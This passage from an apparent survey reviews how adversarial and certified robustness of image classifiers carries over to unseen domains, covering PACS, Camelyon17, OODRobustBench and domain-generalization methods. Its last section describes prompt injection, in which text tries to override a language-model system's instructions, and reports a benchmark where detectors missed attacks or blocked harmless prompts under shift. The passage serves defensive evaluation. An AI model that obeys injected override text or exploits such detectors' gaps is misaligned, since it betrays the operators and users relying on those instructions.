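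The explanation fits the noise results well. At the stronger level, training on noise adds 63 points on the source and 48 on the target, so about three quarters of the benefit transfers. About half transfers for the DCT and affine deformations. Training on rotated images adds 20 points on the source but only 4 on the target, so a network can evidently learn to recognise rotated photographs and paintings without getting much better at rotated sketches.

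The experiment shows that invariance transfers, but not why. For a correctly classified image, $p_A$ is the share of its noisy copies that the base classifier gets right, so the certified radius depends on accuracy under noise. A network that kept its accuracy on noisy target images was therefore bound to have certified robustness there.

### Visual similarity as a predictor

If robustness transferred better between domains that look alike, a hospital could compare its images with the training data before buying a classifier. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this idea on PACS with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, a standard network turns each image into a list of features. If the features of two image collections have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, then

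$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A higher value means less similar collections. The researchers also used R-FID, a variant designed to be harder to fool with small perturbations.

Neither distance predicted how much certified robustness carried over. Photographs were the furthest from the other three domains, with an FID of 34.3 and an R-FID of 87.7, yet robustness transferred best to them. Under translation, the average certified radius was 0.1 higher on the unseen photographs than on the source images.

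The photographs are a weak counterexample because the network had already trained on similar images during pretraining on ImageNet. The FID compares the target only with the paintings, cartoons and sketches used in later training, so it overstates how much the photographs differed from what the network had trained on. Photographs may also be easier to classify than sketches, so a higher score on the target may be only weak evidence of transfer.

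With only four target domains, the experiment could hardly have shown a reliable relationship. Four domains can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of these match the FID ranking perfectly, one in the same order and one in reverse. Even a perfect match would therefore occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Mehra and colleagues offer broader evidence, though they measured clean accuracy rather than certified robustness. They tested models on the photographs and paintings of PACS and on many corrupted versions of PACS images. Accuracy generally fell as the distance from the source data grew, but at one distance it ranged from 75% to 90% for the same training method. Distance may therefore roughly indicate a drop in accuracy but be too imprecise to predict accuracy on a particular domain.

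### Corrupted images and reversed cues

Other researchers have found much larger losses of certified robustness than the 6% on PACS. In a study published at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2022, Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers on clean images and certified them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and digital noise. With ordinary noise training, the average certified radius fell from 0.461 to 0.363 (21%) on CIFAR-10 and from 0.600 to 0.256 (57%) on ImageNet.

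On CIFAR-10, the average radius fell by 6% for corruptions that mostly change fine detail, such as random noise and pixelation, but by 35% for fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, which change an image more gradually from one area to the next. On ImageNet, the loss for this second group was 74%. Sun, Mehra and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise is equally strong at fine and coarse scales, whereas natural images have very little fine detail. The noise therefore changes fine detail far more in proportion, so training on it teaches the network mainly to ignore changes of that kind.

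This might help explain the large drop on Camelyon17, since differences in staining and scanning alter colour and contrast across a whole slide. Nobody has tested that explanation on the hospital data. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found a partial remedy in training on images altered at all scales and rewarding the network for consistent predictions. This raised the average radius on corrupted ImageNet images from 0.256 to 0.397. It also raised the radius on clean images, so the radius was still 47% smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones.

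The training data may explain the contrast with PACS. Sun, Mehra and colleagues trained on one collection of clean images and produced the shifts by applying predefined corruptions to the test images. The PACS classifiers trained on three styles, which may have prepared them for a fourth. The treatment of wrong answers may also explain part of the contrast, since the estimate of 23% for PACS is close to the loss on CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the contrast, because the ImageNet experiments also used ResNet-50.

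Qiao and colleagues tested a harsher shift. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and had the network classify each digit as below five or not. The colour agreed with the correct answer 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the test domain it agreed only 10% of the time, so a network that relied on colour would usually be wrong.

With ordinary noise training at $\sigma=0.12$, the smoothed classifier was right on 18.1% of the test images, while random guessing would give 50%. A variant that rewards consistent answers under noise was right on 12.1%, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.45 on 10.3%, so about 85% of its correct answers were certified to that radius. These correct answers presumably came from digits whose colour happened to agree with the label. The network was probably just as consistent on digits whose colour pointed to the wrong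 label, in which case most of its certificates were for wrong answers.

Their own method, GLEAN, encourages the network to use features whose relation to the label is the same in both training domains. It also limits how much a change to the image can alter those features, which lets the researchers convert a certificate for the features into one for the image. GLEAN raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 64.3%. The theory guarantees that the network gives the same answer for images from different domains if it represents them identically, but not that it learns such representations.

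These experiments differ from those on PACS in both the networks and the shift. Qiao and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for the digits and a four-layer one for photographs of faces and pictures of animals and vehicles. They tied a misleading cue to the label and then reversed it, whereas in PACS each kind of object appears in every style. Their results are therefore compatible with the PACS finding but show that it does not extend to every shift. The certificate experiments did not include TerraIncognita, which would have been a natural test on real images because its backgrounds can mislead a network.

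### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate can mislead users even about the changes it covers. In research, the correct label is known and the image is usually clean, so the radius describes how hard the image would be to attack. In deployment, the correct label is unknown and the image may already contain an adversarial perturbation, in which case the smoothed classifier can certify a wrong answer. They add that an attacker who can see the radii can use them to rule out places to search and find adversarial images more efficiently.

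One reply to part of this argument is that a certificate on a suspicious image is useful if something limits the size of the attack. If an attacker alters a slide by less than the radius certified for the altered version, the original also lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but real attackers need not stay within one, and may rotate the image or change it in some other way that the certificate does not cover.

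The reply also does not show whether the answer on the original slide was right. A classifier's accuracy can fall when it moves to a new domain, and the hospital cannot detect this from the certificates, because a certificate for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. To find out how often the certified answers are right, the hospital needs correctly labelled slides of its own.

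## Tests on many more models and shifts

In 2023, Alhamoud and colleagues compared two ways of hardening one network on five datasets. OODRobustBench, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, examined hundreds of hardened models. Li and colleagues call the 2023 study the most relevant earlier work, but their main finding seems to contradict it. They report that adversarial robustness "suffers from a severe OOD generalization issue", where OOD ("out-of-distribution") refers to data unlike the training data.

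### How the benchmark scores a model

Li and colleagues gathered 706 models. They took 187 from public collections and published work and trained the rest themselves. All but 15 belong to three settings. The largest has 396 models trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, four times the main limit in the 2023 study. Another 239 were trained on CIFAR-10 to resist changes with an overall size of up to 0.5, and 56 were trained on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. Each model had a single source domain, as is usual in research on adversarial training.

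The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. The other eight are alternative image collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Those for ImageNet include artistic renditions of its objects (ImageNet-R), photographs with varied backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet), and images chosen because ResNet-50 networks tend to get them wrong (ImageNet-A). Every model therefore faces 79 shifted test sets as well as the original one. If $R_i$ is robust accuracy on alternative collection $i$, and $R_{jk}$ is robust accuracy under corruption $j$ at strength $k$, the model's score is

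$$R_{\text{shift}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i+\frac{1}{75}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\sum_{k=1}^{5}R_{jk}\right).$$

Each alternative collection makes up an eighth of the score and each type of corruption only a thirtieth, so a very hard collection such as ImageNet-A lowers the score considerably.

Running AutoAttack 80 times on each model would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster. Its scores differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average on unshifted images, and by at most half a point under shift for the ten models they checked.

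### Losses under shift

On average, the models lost 18 points of robust accuracy under dataset shift in the main CIFAR-10 setting, 20 points in the CIFAR-10 setting that limits the perturbation's overall size, and 27 points on ImageNet. Some shifts caused much larger losses in the main CIFAR-10 setting, including 38 points for artistic renditions, 32 for changes in contrast and 30 for fog. Fog and contrast were also among the corruptions that shrank certified radii most in the experiments by Sun, Mehra and colleagues.

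The robust accuracy of the model with the highest source robustness in that setting fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, so the share of its correct answers that survived attack fell from 76% to 58%. By the same split used for the 2023 results, lower clean accuracy accounts for 11.5 of the 26.3 points lost and the lower survival rate for 14.8. Better recognition of shifted images would therefore recover less than half of the loss. On PACS, by contrast, most of the loss came from lower clean accuracy.

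Li and colleagues found that models with more source robustness also lost more points under shift, which they call "diminishing returns". The weakest of the 20 models in their summary for this setting fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18.0 points. It kept 58% of its robustness, although the stronger model kept a larger share, 63%. Each extra point of robustness on the source still brought extra robustness under shift, but less than a point.

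One exception was a model trained with HAT, a method meant to ease the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. Its source robustness was slightly higher than that of a model trained with another method, AWP (60.9% against 60.1%), but it scored lower under dataset shift (35.1% against 38.2%). Three other models trained with HAT did not have such a large drop under noise, so the method alone does not explain it. Models trained with certain kinds of data augmentation also dropped sharply under noise, and Li and colleagues did not establish why.

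They also tested six changes of attack on unshifted images. One used a larger budget, one measured the perturbation's size differently, and the other four recoloured images, warped them or limited the change by its estimated visibility. With these changes, robustness fell by 18 points in the main CIFAR-10 setting, 42 in the other CIFAR-10 setting and 22 on ImageNet. Robustness to one limit on pixel changes predicted robustness to another well, but on CIFAR-10 it barely predicted robustness to warping or to one of the visibility-based attacks.

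### From a fitted line to a predicted ceiling

To see whether source robustness predicts robustness after a shift, Li and colleagues plotted each model with source robustness $x$ on the horizontal axis and shifted robustness $y$ on the vertical axis. Linear regression finds the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line $y=ax+b$. $R^2$ measures the fit. It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line is no better than predicting the average $y$ for every model. $R^2$ was above 0.9 for most dataset shifts.

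The ceiling is the height of the line at $x=100$, or $100a+b$. It estimates how robust a model would be after the shift if it were perfectly robust on its source data. We can estimate it roughly from the two CIFAR-10 models that fell from 70.7% to 44.4% and from 43.3% to 25.3%. The line through them has a slope of $19.1/27.4\approx 0.70$ and an intercept of about $-4.9$, which gives a ceiling of about 65%. Li and colleagues put it at 66% using the full set of models. Their ceilings for the other settings are 71% for CIFAR-10 with a limit on overall size and 43% for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1, so a model ten points more robust on source data would be about one point more robust in fog.

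The prediction assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the models used to fit it. The most robust ImageNet model scored 59.8% on the source, so no data support the last 40 points of the line. The fit also became worse for several shifts, including fog, contrast and noise on CIFAR-10, when Li and colleagues removed the weaker models. So the best models depart most from the line, and they are also the closest to the range where the prediction extends it. The 43% is better treated as a forecast for current training methods than as a limit on what any model could achieve.

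A new method could produce models that score above the line. Li and colleagues measure this by subtracting the line's prediction from a model's actual score. For one large CIFAR-10 network, adding synthetic training images raised source robustness by 9.0 points and shifted robustness by 6.9, but the amount by which it exceeded the prediction rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 points. A method called variation regularization reached 1.5 points above the line, though its clean accuracy was low. Some methods exceeded the prediction by 9 to 16 points when the attack changed, but none came close to that when the data changed.

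The line could help a hospital that has images but no labels. Li and colleagues found that the rate at which two hardened models agree on attacked images also follows a line from source to shifted data. The $R^2$ was 0.99 for a new collection of CIFAR-10-style pictures and 0.95 for one type of noise. Measuring agreement requires no labels, and earlier work used such a line to estimate clean accuracy on unlabelled data. But the hospital would need several hardened models, and the evidence so far comes from small pictures of everyday objects.

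### Why the two conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement is about wording. Alhamoud and colleagues compare hardened models with ordinary ones on the target, while Li and colleagues compare hardened models before and after a shift. The two studies roughly agree by the second measure. The average drop under PGD augmentation was 24 points across the five datasets of the 2023 study, between the benchmark's averages of 20 and 27.

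The table puts the results on one scale. The benchmark's rows show the model with the highest source robustness in each setting.

| Test | Budget | Points lost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 2/255 | 11.7 | 80% |
| PACS | 2/255 | 19.3 | 75% |
| Camelyon17 | 2/255 | 22.3 | 73% |
| OODRobustBench, CIFAR-10 | overall size 0.5 | 24.1 | 72% |
| OfficeHome | 2/255 | 18.3 | 65% |
| OODRobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.3 | 63% |
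| OODRobustBench, ImageNet | 4/255 | 36.2 | 39% |
| TerraIncognita | 2/255 | 48.9 | 7% |

The remaining differences come from the design of the studies. A larger perturbation budget explains some of them, but doubling it in the 2023 study lowered the retained share by only 4 to 7 points on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS. The budget alone cannot explain why the best ImageNet model kept only 39% at 4/255. That model had to distinguish a thousand classes, and its score includes ImageNet-A and the strongest corruptions.

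The number of source domains may also matter, as it may for certificates, because the benchmark's models trained on only one. Neither study isolates this effect. A fair test would be to train one copy of a network on one PACS domain and another copy on three, with the same number of images, and attack both on the same fourth domain. Training on several domains is not enough by itself, since the TerraIncognita models trained on three camera locations and kept almost no robustness at the fourth.

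### Training for robustness on unseen domains

Alhamoud and colleagues left open whether methods designed for new domains would preserve more robustness. Without adversarial training, these methods provide almost no robustness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (NeurIPS 2023), Zou and Liu attacked models trained normally and models trained with six domain-generalization methods. On VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, no method scored above 3% on an unseen domain under PGD at 4/255. Two of the six methods use adversarial perturbations to improve clean accuracy on new domains, and they did no better. Li and colleagues found a similar result for a leading method for handling corrupted images, which scored 83.5% on shifted CIFAR-10 data without an attack and 0.5% with one.

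Zou and Liu proposed two remedies. One is adversarial training on all the source domains together, with a penalty on large network weights. The other, RDANN, also pushes the network to represent the source domains in a way that makes them equally easy to attack. Write $\mathcal{E}_n(h)$ for the average loss under attack of a classifier $h$ on source domain $S_n$. The discrepancy between two domains is

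$$d(S_m,S_n)=\max_{h}\left|\mathcal{E}_m(h)-\mathcal{E}_n(h)\right|,$$

where $h$ ranges over the classifiers that use the network's current features. During training, a second classifier looks for a large difference between the domains, and the network adjusts its features to make that difference small.

The method follows from an upper bound on the loss under attack in the target domain. The bound is the sum of the average loss under attack on the source domains, the discrepancies among the sources, the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of the sources, and some terms that shrink as the training data grow. Developers can try to reduce the source losses and discrepancies, but the distance to the target depends on a domain they have not seen. If that distance is large, the bound guarantees little, even if training makes the source losses and discrepancies small.

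Zou and Liu rotated handwritten digits by six angles from 0° to 75° and tested on each angle after training on the other five. RDANN's robust accuracy was about 95% at the four middle angles but 91% at 0° and 89% at 75°, the angles furthest on average from the others. Distance predicted robustness here, unlike in the PACS experiment with FID, but the digit domains differed only by a known rotation.

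Both remedies averaged about 53% robust accuracy on unseen domains over five datasets, though the 93% score on rotated digits raises that average a lot. On VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, plain adversarial training averaged 40.3% and RDANN 40.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from adversarial training. Plain adversarial training scored 48.1% on PACS and 30.2% on OfficeHome, close to the 45.5% and 25.2% that Alhamoud and colleagues obtained with PGD augmentation at the same budget. This similarity makes it less likely that their results depend on details of their code.

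More recent methods have brought modest gains. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025) trained TAROT on labelled images from one OfficeHome domain and unlabelled images from another, then tested it on the two remaining domains. They compared it with adversarial training on pseudo-labels, which are an ordinary model's guesses about the unlabelled images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy on those two domains averaged 29.8% for TAROT and 28.2% for pseudo-labelling. The published averages show a much larger gap because they include the labelled source domain. Clean accuracy on the two test domains rose more, from 43.3% with pseudo-labelling to 47.9% with TAROT, so the small gain in robustness came from classifying more images correctly, not from making correct answers harder to overturn.

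In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies an image by finding the closest of several text descriptions, so researchers can test it on a dataset without training it on that dataset's labels. The standard way to harden CLIP is to train it further on attacked ImageNet pictures and their class names. Xing and colleagues instead used a million attacked web images with their captions. Over 14 other datasets at a budget of 1/255, their method had an average robust accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 33.0% for the standard method, and a clean accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 51.4%. The original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 62.0%.

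The improvement was uneven. Robust accuracy rose from 36% to 51% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 14% to 12% on satellite images, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. At 4/255, average robust accuracy over all 14 datasets was only 5.9%. CLIP's training images from the web probably included many similar to the test images, so "unseen" means less for CLIP than for a network trained on three styles of picture.

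Testing with a single attack can be misleading. One competing method in this comparison averaged 37.9% under PGD, ahead of the standard method, but 0.07% under AutoAttack. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gain under PGD at 2/255, from 1.4% to 54.5% average robust accuracy on OfficeHome, which calls for caution for the same reason. The 1.4% came from a model without hardening, and the new method trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. The method may suit a hospital that can share its slides with the developers, but the result does not show how robust a finished classifier would be at a hospital whose slides they never had. GLEAN, which aims at certified robustness on new domains, does not use target images, but it was tested on small networks.

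### Prompt-injection detectors

Language-model systems face a related problem in prompt injection, where an attacker writes text that tries to override a system's instructions. The attack doesn't involve small changes to pixel values, so it has no perturbation budget. Some developers place a detector in front of the model to block such text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on familiar data, disguised attacks, new subject areas and formats, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector that was almost perfect on familiar data wrongly blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. Extra training on harmless prompts that looked like attacks nearly removed such errors on prompts written for the benchmark but left many on prompts from elsewhere. Some detectors also missed many more attacks, or blocked more harmless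 text, when the subject area changed. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector, whereas PGD and AutoAttack search for weaknesses in the particular model they attack.
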